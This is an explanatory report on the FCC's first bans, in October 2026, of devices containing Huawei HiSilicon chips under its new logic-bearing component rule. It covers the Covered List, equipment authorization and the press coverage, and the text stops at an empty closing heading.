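# The FCC's first bans on devices containing Huawei chips, October 2026

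## Why could devices with Huawei chips be sold in the United States until October 2026?

On 22 October 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US regulator of radio, telecommunications and devices that emit radio energy, barred a dashboard camera and a wireless video transmitter from the US market. It did so because both contained chips from HiSilicon, a subsidiary of the Chinese company Huawei. They were the first devices barred under the component rule, which took effect on 13 October and lets the FCC refuse a device because of who produced its chips (Smalley, *FCC bans two devices with surveillance chips linked to Huawei*, 2026).

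By October 2026, the FCC had been refusing to approve new devices from Huawei for almost four years. Another company could still build a camera around a Huawei chip and get the camera approved, because the FCC looked at who had produced the finished device and, from December 2025, who had produced any self-contained radio module in it. This gap lasted so long partly because the approval system developed to control radio interference, which doesn't depend on who made the device, and partly because the FCC cannot decide by itself which companies to distrust.

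### How a camera gets approval

Almost all electronics give off radio energy, some on purpose and some as a by-product, and enough of it can disturb other people's radio communications. Section 302 of the Communications Act therefore lets the FCC set rules for such devices, and forbids anyone to make, import, sell or ship one that breaks them. Out of this power came equipment authorization, the approval that most electronic devices need before anyone may import, advertise or sell them in the United States. The FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2021), a proposal to use that approval for security purposes, sets out the two routes by which a device can get it. (The FCC gave its later orders in the same proceeding the same title, so only the year tells them apart.)

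A dashboard camera that sends its pictures to a phone over Wi-Fi, for example, contains a radio transmitter, so its maker has to use the stricter route, certification. A laboratory that the FCC recognises tests the camera against the technical limits for its type. The maker then applies to a Telecommunication Certification Body (TCB). The FCC has allowed these private bodies to grant certifications since 1998, and they have handled all applications since 2014. The application contains the test data, technical documents and a signed statement that everything in it is true. The TCB checks the application against the FCC's rules and decides whether to certify the camera. It has to consult the FCC first only in certain cases, such as when a device uses new technology or no recognised test for it exists.

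If the TCB approves the camera, the grant appears in a public database under a unique code, the FCC ID, and the maker must label the camera with that code. The TCB or the FCC can set the grant aside within 30 days if the camera breaks the rules. After that, the FCC can still revoke it, for instance over a false statement in the application. The process depends heavily on honest paperwork. In July 2026, the FCC opened proceedings against a laboratory in Shenzhen that, according to the FCC, had relied on copied-and-pasted test results for 40 products.

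A camera without a radio, such as one that only records to a memory card, can generally use a simpler procedure, the Supplier's Declaration of Conformity (SDoC). The manufacturer, assembler or importer arranges the measurements, declares that the device meets the rules, names a responsible party in the United States and keeps the records in case the FCC asks for them. No outside body reviews the device, and because there is no application, it gets no FCC ID. Some electronics with very low emissions, including certain devices for use only in vehicles or household appliances, needed no approval at all.

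In 2021 the laboratories measured emissions, and the rules covered human exposure to radio energy and whether mobile phones worked with hearing aids. Applicants also had to certify that they complied with the Anti-Drug Abuse Act of 1988. Neither route had a provision covering equipment from companies that the government considered a security risk, or chips from those companies. A camera with a Huawei processor therefore passed if it stayed within the emission limits.

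The authorization system was nevertheless a strong way to keep products out, because a device that needs authorization can't legally be imported or marketed until the FCC grants it, with a few exceptions. The FCC noted in its 2021 proposal that if it stopped authorizing a product, importing and marketing that product would be banned without any further rule. But each authorization covers a model, so refusing authorization stops only new models. When the FCC (2026) acted against foreign-made robots in July 2026, for example, it explained that shops could keep importing and selling the models it had already approved, and that owners could keep using theirs.

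### Who decides which companies the FCC refuses

Congress supplied the list of what to refuse, and it left the FCC very little say over the contents. Under the Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act, which became law in March 2020, the FCC must publish the communications equipment and services that pose "an unacceptable risk" to US national security or to the safety of people in the United States. This is the Covered List. Equipment gets onto it only through a determination from one of four sources:

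- an interagency body of the executive branch with expertise in national security, such as the Federal Acquisition Security Council
- the Department of Commerce, acting under a 2019 executive order on the technology supply chain
- Congress itself, through the definition of covered equipment in section 889 of the defence authorization act for 2019
- a national security agency, such as the FBI, the National Security Agency, the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security, or the office of the Director of National Intelligence

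The FCC concluded in December 2020 that it had to accept determinations from these sources and could not accept them from anyone else. Its Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau, which keeps the list, adds entries without first seeking public comment or doing its own technical analysis. To be removed from the list, a company has to persuade the source that made the determination.

The act's second condition is that the equipment must be capable of redirecting users' data or making it visible, of letting someone disrupt a network remotely, or of "otherwise posing an unacceptable risk". This excludes little, because the last phrase more or less repeats the first condition, and the FCC reads "capable" to include anything the equipment could possibly do, even if nobody ordinarily uses it that way. Listing equipment is therefore a judgement about risk and doesn't require anyone to show that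 a particular device ever spied on anyone.

Congress named telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese manufacturer, in Section 889, and the FCC had to include both companies on its Covered List. The FCC published the first Covered List on 12 March 2021 in *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Publication of the List* (2021). It also includes the radio maker Hytera and the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua. The entries for those three apply only to equipment used for public safety, government buildings, critical infrastructure or other national security purposes, while the entries for Huawei and ZTE have no such limit. The list does not name HiSilicon, Huawei's chip designer, but a footnote extends every entry to the company's subsidiaries and affiliates, which makes HiSilicon a Covered List entity.

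The Entity List, which the Department of Commerce maintains, restricts what American and other suppliers may export to Huawei, so it would not have stopped anyone from bringing a camera with a HiSilicon chip into the United States. The Covered List is the one that affects what may enter the US market from Huawei. The Tom's Hardware article *FCC issues first bans under new chip-level rule* confuses the two when it refers to parts from Chinese manufacturers "on US export restriction lists", although it later names the Covered List.

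### Listing by producer and listing by place

Until December 2025 every entry on the Covered List concerned a particular producer or provider. Then the executive branch began to send the FCC determinations about whole categories of goods made abroad, whoever makes them. The main equipment entries now look like this:

| Equipment | Date of listing | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei and ZTE telecommunications equipment | March 2021 | Producer |
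| Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua telecommunications and video surveillance equipment, for certain uses | March 2021 | Producer |
| Foreign-made drones and their critical components | December 2025 | Place of production |
| Foreign-made consumer routers | March 2026 | Place of production |
| Foreign-made mobile robots and connected power inverters | July 2026 | Place of production |

Under a listing by producer, a Huawei phone is covered equipment wherever Huawei assembles it. A listing by place of production applies to any company's products made in that place, including those of American brands. The FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026), the order that contains the component rule, records that routers from Netgear, Adtran, Amazon and its subsidiary eero needed a "Conditional Approval". The Department of War (the renamed Department of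 Defense) or the Department of Homeland Security can grant this exemption for goods it finds safe enough.

According to Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs*, a product is foreign unless it meets the federal standard for a "domestic end product". Broadly, it must be manufactured in the United States, and domestic components must make up more than 65 per cent of its component cost, a threshold that rises to 75 per cent in 2029. A device assembled abroad is foreign even if it was designed in the United States. The firm adds that the listings formally apply to every foreign country but that most observers take China to be the target.

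These category listings have also been less stable than the entry for Huawei. Within about two weeks of listing foreign drones, the FCC removed some of them because the Department of War had found that they posed no unacceptable risk, and it later removed toy drones. The definition of a power inverter also changed within weeks.

The component rule applies only to listings based on who made the equipment. A HiSilicon chip can therefore count against a camera from any brand, but a chip does not count against a camera merely because it was made in a foreign factory.

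### From section 889 to the vote of July 2026

Congress first restricted what the federal government itself could buy. Section 889, which it passed in August 2018, forbids federal agencies to buy equipment from the five Chinese companies, or systems that use such equipment as a "substantial or essential component". Starting two years after the act, agencies also could not contract with firms that used such equipment. The law therefore covered Huawei technology inside other companies' products from the start, but only when the federal government was the customer.

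The next measures restricted subsidies. In November 2019 the FCC barred telecommunications companies from spending money from its Universal Service Fund, which supports phone and internet service, on equipment from companies it had designated as threats. It finalised its designations of Huawei and ZTE in June 2020. The Secure Networks Act extended the ban to other FCC subsidies for network equipment and created a programme to pay carriers to remove the listed equipment. When the Covered List first appeared in March 2021, it had only these practical effects. A company could still buy Huawei equipment with its own money, and a TCB could still certify it.

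On 17 June 2021 the FCC proposed to close that route by refusing to authorize anything on the list. Applicants would have had to attest that no equipment, "including component part", consisted of covered equipment, and the FCC asked whether it should also require a parts list. Many commenters opposed an attestation about components, according to the Federal Register (2025), the government's official gazette.

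While the FCC's proceeding was still pending, Congress passed the Secure Equipment Act, which became law on 11 November 2021. The Act gave the FCC one year to adopt rules in that proceeding under which it would no longer review or approve applications for equipment on the Covered List. The FCC adopted them on 11 November 2022, the day of the deadline.

The result was close to a complete ban on Huawei's own products. The FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2022) prohibits the authorization of all telecommunications and video surveillance equipment from Huawei, ZTE and their subsidiaries and affiliates. It also stops approvals for Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua until the FCC has accepted a plan to keep their equipment out of the uses that Congress named. Hikvision and Dahua later challenged this part of the order in court, with partial success.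 Companies on the list could no longer use the SDoC route to approve any of their own products, and covered equipment lost the exemptions for low-emission devices. Every applicant for certification had to sign a statement that the device was not covered equipment and say whether the applicant was on the list.

The FCC decided that the record was not good enough to justify requiring a statement about individual components, and asked the public for more comment. Its questions show why it hesitated. It would have had to say which components were dangerous, and it was considering whether to treat those that process and keep data differently from those that only process it. It did not know how many products contained the components in question, what substitutes would cost, or how long the affected products stayed on the market. It also worried that a sudden ban could do harm if manufacturers had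 no time to find other suppliers.

In 2024, for example, a dashcam company could buy a HiSilicon processor, send the finished camera to a laboratory, and sign the new statement in good faith, because neither the company nor its camera was on the list. If Huawei had put the same processor in its own camera, the TCB would have had to refuse it. The order also left existing approvals in force, according to an FCC notice of June 2026. The FCC adopted a procedure for stopping the import and sale of covered models it had already approved only in October 2025.

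The FCC returned to the issue of component parts on 28 October 2025. In an announcement before the vote, it had promised to close the "component parts loophole". The commissioners adopted a narrower measure, and in its release after the vote, the FCC (2025) referred instead to the "modular transmitter loophole".

A modular transmitter is a complete radio on a small board that needs only power and an input signal. Manufacturers buy these modules to add Wi-Fi or a cellular connection to a product without designing a radio. Under the FCC's rules, a module can have its own authorization, and a company that builds an authorized module into a larger product needs no further approval as long as the product keeps to the terms of that authorization. A Huawei module approved before the 2022 order could therefore have been built into new products for years. From 26 December 2025, the FCC refused to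 authorize any module that is covered equipment, or any device that contains one, even if it had approved the module before.

The FCC's argument for barring devices with covered modules also limited the ban. A module of this kind can receive its own authorization, so it can itself be covered equipment, and the FCC reasoned that approving a device that contained a covered module in effect approved the module. Some commenters objected that only the four sources in the Secure Networks Act could decide whether a component was covered. According to the Federal Register summary, the FCC replied that it was prohibiting only components that were already covered equipment, and that it had no independent power to add equipment to the list. The argument about modules did not apply to a video processor, which is not a self-contained transmitter and cannot broadcast on its own. A dashcam with a HiSilicon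 processor and a Wi-Fi module from an unlisted company was therefore still acceptable.

In the same document, the FCC asked whether it should also refuse devices with "logic-bearing" hardware, meaning parts that process data, from companies on the list. It took the term from a 2023 filing by Team Telecom, the group of federal agencies that advises it on foreign involvement in US telecommunications. On 22 July 2026, Chairman Brendan Carr and Commissioners Gomez and Trusty all voted to refuse such devices. According to the FCC (2026) release on the vote, if the FCC would have to refuse a device had a listed company produced it, it will also refuse the device when it contains a "smart" part from that company. To extend the ban beyond modules, the FCC relied on its own technical finding that such a device carries "essentially the same unacceptable risks" as one produced entirely by the listed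 company. The rule took effect on 13 October, and until then a TCB had no reason to reject a camera for containing a HiSilicon processor.

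## Which two devices did the FCC block, and on what grounds?

The FCC barred a dashboard camera, which films the road from behind a car's windscreen, and a wireless video transmitter, which sends a camera's live picture to a screen or receiver. It announced both bans together on 22 October, nine days after the component rule took effect.

### The FCC's reasons

Both devices contained logic-bearing components from HiSilicon. *Covered List Roundup*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley dated 27 October, gives this as the legal basis for the FCC's action.

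According to Smalley, the FCC also described the chips by quoting HiSilicon's own marketing, which advertised products "designed for the surveillance market" with "[b]uilt in detection algorithms for human faces". FCC Chairman Brendan Carr went further in a statement that Smalley summarises as calling the products potential spyware. He said that video devices with surveillance chips from companies on the Covered List "pose an obvious and unacceptable risk to the nation and our people". Carr added the word "obvious" to the Secure Networks Act's phrase "unacceptable risk".

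The marketing phrases are weaker evidence than they sound. In the camera trade, "surveillance" covers ordinary security cameras, and TechRadar's *The FCC has started to ban gadgets with 'foreign surveillance chips' inside* notes that chips of this kind typically go into home security cameras and dashcams. A built-in algorithm shows what the chip can do, but the company that builds the dashcam may never switch it on. The reasons Smalley reports don't include a test of either device or an instance of one sending pictures to someone who shouldn't have them.

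The FCC didn't need such evidence. Under the component rule, a HiSilicon processor without face detection should have led to the same result.

The word "surveillance" could still have mattered legally, because the FCC's ban on Huawei's own products covers telecommunications equipment and video surveillance equipment. A wireless video transmitter arguably counts as telecommunications equipment, but a dashcam that records for its owner is harder to classify. If the chip's maker says it designed the chip for surveillance, the FCC can more easily treat a camera that contains it as surveillance equipment.

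### What kind of decision it was

"Block" could mean that a TCB (a private certification body) rejected the devices on its own, that the FCC told it to reject them, or that the FCC set aside approvals a TCB had already granted.

The evidence suggests that the FCC blocked the devices before approving them. 俄罗斯卫星通讯社's *美国首次禁售含有黑名单公司芯片的第三方设备* (2026), a report from the Chinese-language service of Russia's state news agency, quotes the FCC describing the rule as a ban on authorizing devices with smart components from blacklisted companies. When the FCC adopted the rule in July, it also said that it was banning "new devices". Smalley writes that the agency won't let the products enter the market, and doesn't mention any withdrawal from shops.

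*Covered List Roundup* says the Office of Engineering and Technology, the FCC staff office that runs equipment authorization, "precluded" the two products from being marketed or sold in the United States. This suggests that staff made the decision under a rule the commissioners had already adopted, with no separate vote on the dashcam or the transmitter. The office probably told one or more TCBs to refuse certification, though it may instead have set aside approvals that were only a few days old.

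The FCC may not have published an order behind the announcement. For the two bans, Wiley links to a document from the numbering series that the FCC uses for press releases and fact sheets. For a waiver that the same office granted that week, Wiley links to a numbered staff decision. The waiver allowed hardware changes to a robot the FCC had approved before it listed foreign-made robots. (TechRadar identifies the recipient as Intel, and the products as its foreign-made factory robots.) If the press release is the only public document on the bans, outsiders have little to check the FCC's reasoning against and can't see, for example, how it classified the dashcam.

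### When the makers applied

The FCC exempted applications that were already pending on 13 October. The press accounts give no filing date for either device, but if the FCC applied the exemption as written, both makers filed on or after 13 October and the FCC decided within nine days.

Two companies sought approval for devices with HiSilicon chips after the rule was in force, almost three months after the FCC had adopted it. 赖 (2026) explains in *美国首次动用新规，搭载海思芯片的设备被拦截*, an article for the Chinese news site Guancha, that applicants must now confirm that their devices contain no prohibited components. The makers may have declared the chips, not known that HiSilicon's products counted, or signed a false confirmation. The FCC did not explain how it learned of the chips.

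### Who made the devices

TechRadar calls the two gadgets "unnamed". Neither Smalley nor 赖 gives a manufacturer, a brand, a model number or an FCC ID.

A refusal would partly explain this, because a device that never received a grant would not appear in the public database as an approved product. The FCC could still have named the makers in its announcement. Without names, shops and buyers can't check whether a dashcam already on sale is closely related to the one the FCC refused, and nobody can ask the makers for their side.

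Somewhat more is known about the chip. Tom's Hardware, which relies on a report in The Verge, links the bans to HiSilicon's Smart Vision line and describes one model from it, the Hi3516CV610.

### Errors in the coverage

On 22 October the FCC applied a rule about components to two products without changing the Covered List. TechRadar incorrectly reported that the FCC had added them to the list. The FCC cannot add equipment on its own initiative. When it added foreign-made robots and power inverters in July, for example, it was acting on determinations by an interagency body that the White House had convened.

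A company that replaces the HiSilicon chip with one from an unlisted supplier removes the reason for the refusal and can apply again. A new chip would not be enough if the product itself were on the list.

TechRadar also called the chip company "HiVision" instead of HiSilicon, an error that could lead readers to confuse it with Hikvision, a camera maker with its own, narrower entry on the Covered List. Smalley names the company correctly but writes that HiSilicon "was included on the list". Only its parent is listed by name, as 赖 correctly explains.

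Companies other than the Huawei subsidiary built the banned devices, which is why the FCC needed the component rule to block them. A subheading at Tom's Hardware incorrectly describes them as the subsidiary's own "surveillance products" and gives the AI chip inside as the reason for the ban, which did not depend on the AI.

The FCC had been refusing devices with listed companies' radio modules since December 2025. Its press release was therefore a little too simple in stating, according to Smalley, that the agency had not previously banned "otherwise lawful devices" from including parts made by listed companies. 赖 makes the same mistake, counting communication modules among the parts that manufacturers could still buy from listed companies under the old rules.

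The most consequential error in the press coverage was confusing face detection with face tracking or face recognition. Detection finds a face in the picture, tracking follows it from frame to frame, and only recognition establishes whose face it is. HiSilicon's phrase, as the FCC quoted it, refers to detection, but press reports variously used all three terms. Russia's state news agency published two different versions within three hours. The earlier one, 俄罗斯卫星通讯社's *美国封禁两款含有中国制造“监控芯片”的设备* (2026), summarises a Reuters report and uses the correct term.

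| Report | Wording | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Smalley, quoting the FCC | "detection algorithms for human faces" | Detection |
| 俄罗斯卫星通讯社, 08:22 Beijing time | 人脸检测算法 | Face detection algorithms |
| 俄罗斯卫星通讯社, 11:05 Beijing time | 人脸识别技术 | Face recognition technology |
| 赖 | 人脸识别算法 | Face recognition algorithms |
| Tom's Hardware, headline | "face tracking" | Tracking |

The phrase the FCC quoted doesn't support the claim that the dashcam could identify passers-by, though a reader of the versions that mention recognition would conclude that the FCC had found it could.

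### Reactions

Huawei did not immediately respond to Smalley's request for comment. The makers of the two devices remain unidentified, so their views are unknown.

The Chinese statements in the press were general. The earlier report by 俄罗斯卫星通讯社 ends by saying that China's foreign ministry has repeatedly stated that China firmly opposes the United States stretching the concept of national security to suppress Chinese companies, and that it will keep taking necessary measures to protect them. The report does not present this as a reply to the two bans.

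The article restates the official objections and adds that protectionism will not make the United States more competitive. It treats the bans as a turning point, when American pressure on China's technology industry moved from finished products to chips and other parts. It also argues that such FCC restrictions disrupt supply chains and raise prices for American consumers.

Wiley took the action as a sign that the FCC is committed to enforcing the component rule. The firm warned manufacturers and sellers that compliance may be difficult because there is no central list of the companies whose components trigger a refusal. HiSilicon was easy to identify because both the chip designer and its connection to Huawei are well known, but a manufacturer could much more easily overlook an obscure affiliate.

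### Refusals after 22 October

As of 27 October, *Covered List Roundup* described only the dashcam and the transmitter as blocked under the component rule. The FCC's announcements may undercount later cases, because TCBs have to apply the rule to every certification application, and one that finds a HiSilicon chip can reject the device without the FCC issuing a press release.

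## What does the component rule forbid, and what does it leave alone?

Under the component rule, the FCC and the TCBs may not authorize a device when three things are true:

1. The device contains a logic-bearing hardware component, broadly any part that handles data digitally.
2. A Covered List entity produced that component.
3. The FCC would have to refuse the whole device if the same entity had produced it.

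The component rule applies no matter who built the rest of the device. The commissioners adopted it in July, as section 2.903(b)(2) of the FCC's regulations, in the *Third Report and Order and Third Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026). The rule applies to both routes to authorization, so a company can't avoid it by making a Supplier's Declaration of Conformity for a camera without a radio.

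Summaries of the rule sometimes omit the last condition. Lerman Senter's *FCC Changes Equipment Authorization Rules* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, describes a ban on putting logic-bearing parts from listed companies into wireless equipment. That description is too broad. The FCC judges a device containing a HiSilicon chip as if Huawei had produced the whole device, and some devices would pass even then, so the rule does not ban the chips outright.

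### Which parts count as logic-bearing

The FCC defines a logic-bearing hardware component in section 2.902 of its regulations. A part can qualify in either of two ways:

- it generates and uses timing signals at more than 9,000 pulses a second, and it uses digital techniques
- it generates and uses radio frequency energy in order to process data, for example to compute, record, sort, store or retrieve it

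The part can be as small as a single integrated circuit or as large as a module or a complete system inside a larger system.

The timing signals, which engineers call a clock, are regular electrical pulses that set the pace for each step a digital circuit takes. The clock in a modern camera processor produces hundreds of millions of pulses a second or more. Even the crystal in a quartz watch vibrates 32,768 times a second, so the threshold exempts hardly any digital electronics.

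The FCC chose the threshold of 9,000 cycles a second, or 9 kilohertz, for legal reasons unrelated to how dangerous a chip might be. Its power over devices under section 302 of the Communications Act comes from their potential to cause radio interference, and 9 kilohertz is the lowest frequency at which it regulates that interference.

The requirement of digital techniques excludes more. The electronic ballast in a fluorescent lamp and the transducer in an ultrasonic cleaner both oscillate faster than 9 kilohertz, but neither contains any logic, so the FCC leaves them out. Its other examples include these:

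| Logic-bearing | Not logic-bearing |
|---|---|
| Battery management system | Plain battery cell |
| Motor controller or driver board | Bare motor |
| Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and cellular chipsets | Wires, cables and connectors |
| Semiconductors that run their own firmware | Simple resistors, capacitors and inductors |
| Chips that create and check cryptographic keys | Housings, brackets and fasteners |

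The FCC hedged on two of these, writing that a battery management system "likely contains control logic" and that a motor driver board "would likely qualify". It described the parts outside the rule as fixed, non-digital and non-programmable. A part apparently has to be all three to fall outside the rule, so the rule would still cover a hard-wired digital timer even though nobody can reprogram it.

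Most of the wording comes from the FCC's older definition of a "digital device", in section 15.3(k), which manufacturers already know from the rules on stray emissions. That definition covers only products that emit radio energy as a by-product. The FCC dropped this restriction so that the new definition would also cover Wi-Fi chips and other parts that transmit on purpose, and called this the only substantial difference between the two.

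The old definition applied to a "device or system", and the new one extends to individual chips, which may also matter. A complete digital product normally generates its own clock signal, but many small chips take theirs from a neighbouring part. It is arguable whether a simple memory chip of that kind "generates and uses" timing signals or only uses them. The FCC left such questions to its Office of Engineering and Technology. They don't affect a camera's main processor, which generates clock signals internally.

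### When a listed company counts as the producer

The FCC reads "produced by" broadly. It explained in October 2025 that a company probably produces a device if it has substantial responsibility for, or control over, any major stage of creating it. Design, development, manufacture and assembly all count, and a device can have several producers. If the FCC applies the same reading to components, HiSilicon produces the chips it designs even though other companies fabricate them. An unlisted company's chip could also fall under the rule if a listed company manufactures it.

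The FCC said in 2025, however, that it did not mean to treat the origin of a design as decisive on its own. Eagle Electronics, an American company that makes radio modules, had argued that doing so would stop American firms from taking over a foreign design, securing it and manufacturing it at home. Telit Cinterion, another module producer, wants the FCC to take a broader view and count any company that signs a device's firmware, controls its updates or holds its cryptographic keys.

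In July the FCC asked whether to add a definition to its rules and whether to include an exception like Eagle's. HiSilicon would gain little from that exception, because it sells finished chips under its own name. A chip that an American firm developed from licensed HiSilicon circuitry would be a harder case.

### A dashcam with a HiSilicon chip

The processor in a dashcam is plainly a logic-bearing component, and HiSilicon is a Covered List entity through Huawei. Whether the rule bars the dashcam therefore depends on whether the FCC would refuse the same dashcam if Huawei had produced it. The FCC would refuse it only if it counts as telecommunications equipment or video surveillance equipment.

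A dashcam could reasonably be called video surveillance equipment. It films the road and everyone on it, and many models also monitor the car while it is parked, much as a security camera would. But most owners buy one to have a record if they crash, and usually nobody looks at the footage unless something happens.

Whether a dashcam is telecommunications equipment depends more on how it sends its recordings. For the Covered List, the FCC's regulations define communications equipment as electronic equipment used in fixed and mobile networks that provide "advanced communications service", which in practice means broadband. A dashcam that uploads through a built-in cellular connection fits this definition well. One that only sends clips to the owner's phone over Wi-Fi fits less well, and one that only records to a memory card hardly fits at all.

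The press accounts don't report which of the two categories the FCC relied on, but the choice affects other products. If the FCC relied on the filming, the ban would also cover a dashcam that has a HiSilicon chip but no radio. If it relied on the wireless connection, such a dashcam might be allowed. In the July order, the FCC wrote that it applies the restriction only to parts inside "communications equipment requiring FCC authorization". The maker of an offline dashcam could cite that limit, although the FCC also treats the surveillance cameras on the Covered List as communications equipment.

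The component rule should not bar a microwave oven with a HiSilicon control chip and no network connection. Even if Huawei sold the oven, it would be neither telecommunications nor video surveillance equipment, so the chip can't turn another company's oven into covered equipment. The FCC's rules provide for such products by requiring listed companies to use certification even for equipment that is not covered, which would make no sense if everything those companies made were banned.

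### A camera with a Hikvision part

Hikvision's entry is harder to apply because it depends on what people use the equipment for. Suppose an unlisted camera company buys an image-processing board from Hikvision. The board is logic-bearing and Hikvision produced it, but the FCC can't tell from the camera where a customer will install it.

The FCC already refuses to authorize any of Hikvision's own cameras until it has approved the company's plan for keeping them out of the listed uses. The component rule treats the unlisted company's camera the same way, even if it is meant for a child's bedroom. Once the commissioners approve a plan, the FCC would authorize the camera for homes and other uses outside the listing.

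The plan has to come from Hikvision, so the company that built the camera depends on its supplier's dealings with the FCC. The company could probably get approval fastest by buying a different board.

Hikvision could not have got a plan approved before July 2026 either, because the FCC first needed a valid definition of "critical infrastructure". A federal appeals court had thrown out the previous one in 2024 because the FCC had not justified including everything "connected to" critical infrastructure. In the July order, the FCC adopted the definition in the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, which covers systems and assets so vital that losing them would have a "debilitating impact" on national security, the economy, or public health or safety. The FCC's guidance refers to 16 sectors, including energy, water, commercial facilities, and food and agriculture, so the plan might still have to address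 cameras in shopping centres and food factories.

Dickinson Wright's *The FCC Looks Inside the Box* groups Hikvision and Dahua with Huawei and ZTE as companies whose components can block a device. That grouping is accurate until the FCC approves a plan for Hikvision or Dahua. Huawei and ZTE don't have that option, because their entries on the FCC's Covered List cover every use.

### Approved devices and pending applications

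The rule applies only to new authorizations, so a dashcam with a HiSilicon chip can stay on sale if it was approved before the rule took effect.

A manufacturer probably can't take an approved dashcam with another company's processor and switch to a HiSilicon chip under the old approval. The FCC wrote that nobody may modify an approved device in a way that would make it prohibited under section 2.903, which now contains the component rule. But elsewhere in the order and in part of the new regulations, the FCC refers to changes that turn a device into "covered" equipment. That wording might not include the chip switch, because a dashcam with a HiSilicon chip is not itself on the Covered List. The broader statement fits the rule's purpose better, since otherwise a company could get a device approved with a permitted chip and replace the chip afterwards.

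A pending application loses its exemption if the applicant amends it after the rule's effective date to "add, substitute, or change" any logic-bearing part. This applies even if the new part has nothing to do with a listed company, because the FCC treats the amended application as a new one.

The law firm Pillsbury (2026) says the FCC added the exemption after "significant industry advocacy". The FCC reasoned that these applicants had prepared their paperwork under the old rules and might have to start again if they had to replace a chip. It expected few such applications. It refused to give everyone else a long transition, because manufacturers could have used it to flood the market with devices the rule was about to exclude.

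The exemption also covers SDoC applications "filed with the Commission or a TCB" before the rule took effect. This is odd, because suppliers using the SDoC route don't file applications with either.

### Why the rule started on 13 October

Under paragraph 38 of the order, the component rule takes effect 30 days after publication in the Federal Register. The order gives no calendar date. The FCC's *Erratum* (2026), a list of corrections from 13 August, kept the 30-day period and set fixed dates only for some duties of online marketplaces.

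Lerman Senter gives 8 September as the start date. That was the deadline for comments on the further proposals that the FCC (2026) published in the Federal Register on 7 August. The notice did not contain the final rule, so it did not start the 30-day period. The firm may have assumed that the proposals and the rule had the same timetable.

Pillsbury gives 13 October as the rule's effective date, and Smalley confirms that it took effect that day. Pillsbury appears to have had the date before the September comment deadlines passed, so the notice publishing the final rule probably specified it.

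### Parts and software outside the rule

The component rule covers only hardware. The FCC left out software and firmware, the low-level software that runs a particular piece of hardware, because the comments it had received gave too little support for including them and because it expected enforcement to be difficult. The rule therefore bars a dashcam with a HiSilicon processor no matter who wrote its software, but a dashcam with an unlisted company's processor could run software that Huawei wrote and still pass. Kaspersky, a Russian company, is an exception because the Covered List itself includes equipment with its security software built in.

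The rule also allows chips from Chinese companies that are not Covered List entities. David Feith and Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, suggested excluding parts from any company that a foreign adversary owns, controls or has jurisdiction over. That would have covered practically the whole Chinese chip industry. The FCC found little support for the idea and saw "enormous practical challenges" in it, but kept the question open. The FCC's *Final Regulatory Flexibility Analysis*, which deals with the effects on small businesses, added that a ban this broad would impose "sweeping and disproportionate burdens" on them.

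The rule can still expand without a new vote. Chris McGuire, a technology policy analyst, asked the FCC to list the chipmakers that Congress restricted in government purchasing through section 5949 of the defence authorization act for 2023. They include SMIC, China's largest contract chip manufacturer. The FCC had to decline, but it noted that the component rule would cover these companies' chips if one of the sources that control the Covered List made a determination about their communications equipment.

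Listing a product by where it is made doesn't trigger the component rule. The order mentions only drones and routers, but the same reasoning applies to the power inverters and advanced robots that the FCC listed six days after the vote, as another alert by Pillsbury (2026) explains. A company that makes robots in Japan, for example, can still supply chips for an American camera.

The FCC has one listing for drones by place of production and, since December 2025, another by producer. The second covers communications and video surveillance equipment from the producers in section 1709 of the defence authorization act for 2025, which names the Chinese drone maker DJI. A DJI processing board in another company's camera can therefore trigger the component rule. A foreign-made critical drone component may also be covered equipment itself, whoever made it.

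### The dispute over how broad the rule should be

Several trade groups told the FCC that it was about to go too far. By the FCC's account, the wireless industry association CTIA argued that "logic-bearing hardware" was "simply not specific enough" for companies to know which equipment the FCC would refuse. The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) called such broad categories "overbroad and unworkable". Garmin, whose products include dashcams, asked for "bright line rules" that identify the components.

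The FCC wrote a definition in section 2.902 rather than adopting a list of components, and based it on one the industry already used. This answers most of the complaint about vagueness. Almost every digital part qualifies, so a manufacturer can usually ignore what a part does and just find out who produced it. But the definition is clear because it is very broad, and its breadth was the critics' other objection.

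CTIA proposed limiting the rule to components that can route or redirect users' data or make it visible, two of the capabilities that the Secure Networks Act mentions. The FCC answered that the act also covers equipment "otherwise posing an unacceptable risk", and that a compromised chip could do harm without handling any traffic, for example by producing power spikes that disrupt communications.

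The choice of test probably made no difference to the dashcam. Its main processor handles the pictures, so it arguably has access to user data even under CTIA's approach. The tests would differ more for a part such as a battery management chip, which normally doesn't handle recordings. The FCC's test includes that chip if a Covered List entity produced it and the device is of a kind that the entity couldn't get authorized.

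ITI and others also warned that the rule would cover harmless components, including some with no radio function. The FCC pointed to the 9-kilohertz threshold and said the rule covered only parts within its authority. This is a weak reply to the objection about harmless parts, because harmless digital chips also run faster than 9 kilohertz. The FCC's better argument is that a manufacturer or buyer can't easily tell a harmless chip from a dangerous one, since malicious circuitry may lie dormant for years.

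In its analysis for small businesses, the FCC called the ban on logic-bearing components one of several "minimal changes" that clarified earlier measures and should cost small companies little. That is hard to reconcile with the order, which prohibited dashcam designs that had been acceptable.

Other commenters thought the FCC had not gone far enough. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, wanted it to refuse devices with any component from a listed company, in a December 2025 comment by Jack Burnham and Annie Fixler. In a later paper, FDD (2026) approved of the FCC's move towards banning whole classes of products, arguing that some foreign adversaries pose risks too systemic to address by listing particular firms.

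The FCC agreed with the comment's general aim but kept the limit. It reasoned that a part with logic can carry out instructions, accept new firmware or respond to a remote signal, while nails, paint and glue can't. It also thought the narrower rule fitted its legal authority better. The FCC has the better argument if the aim is to prevent spying and sabotage, but FDD's proposal makes more sense if the aim is to stop American products from depending on these suppliers at all.

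McGuire wanted the ban to include software and firmware. He pointed out that a logic-bearing component runs its own firmware beneath the device's operating system, where a compromise is more powerful and harder to detect. The FCC quoted this argument in support of the hardware rule but left firmware out. The rule still keeps out firmware built into a HiSilicon chip, because it bans the chip itself, but it doesn't cover a listed company's code on someone else's hardware.

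### What the FCC has proposed since

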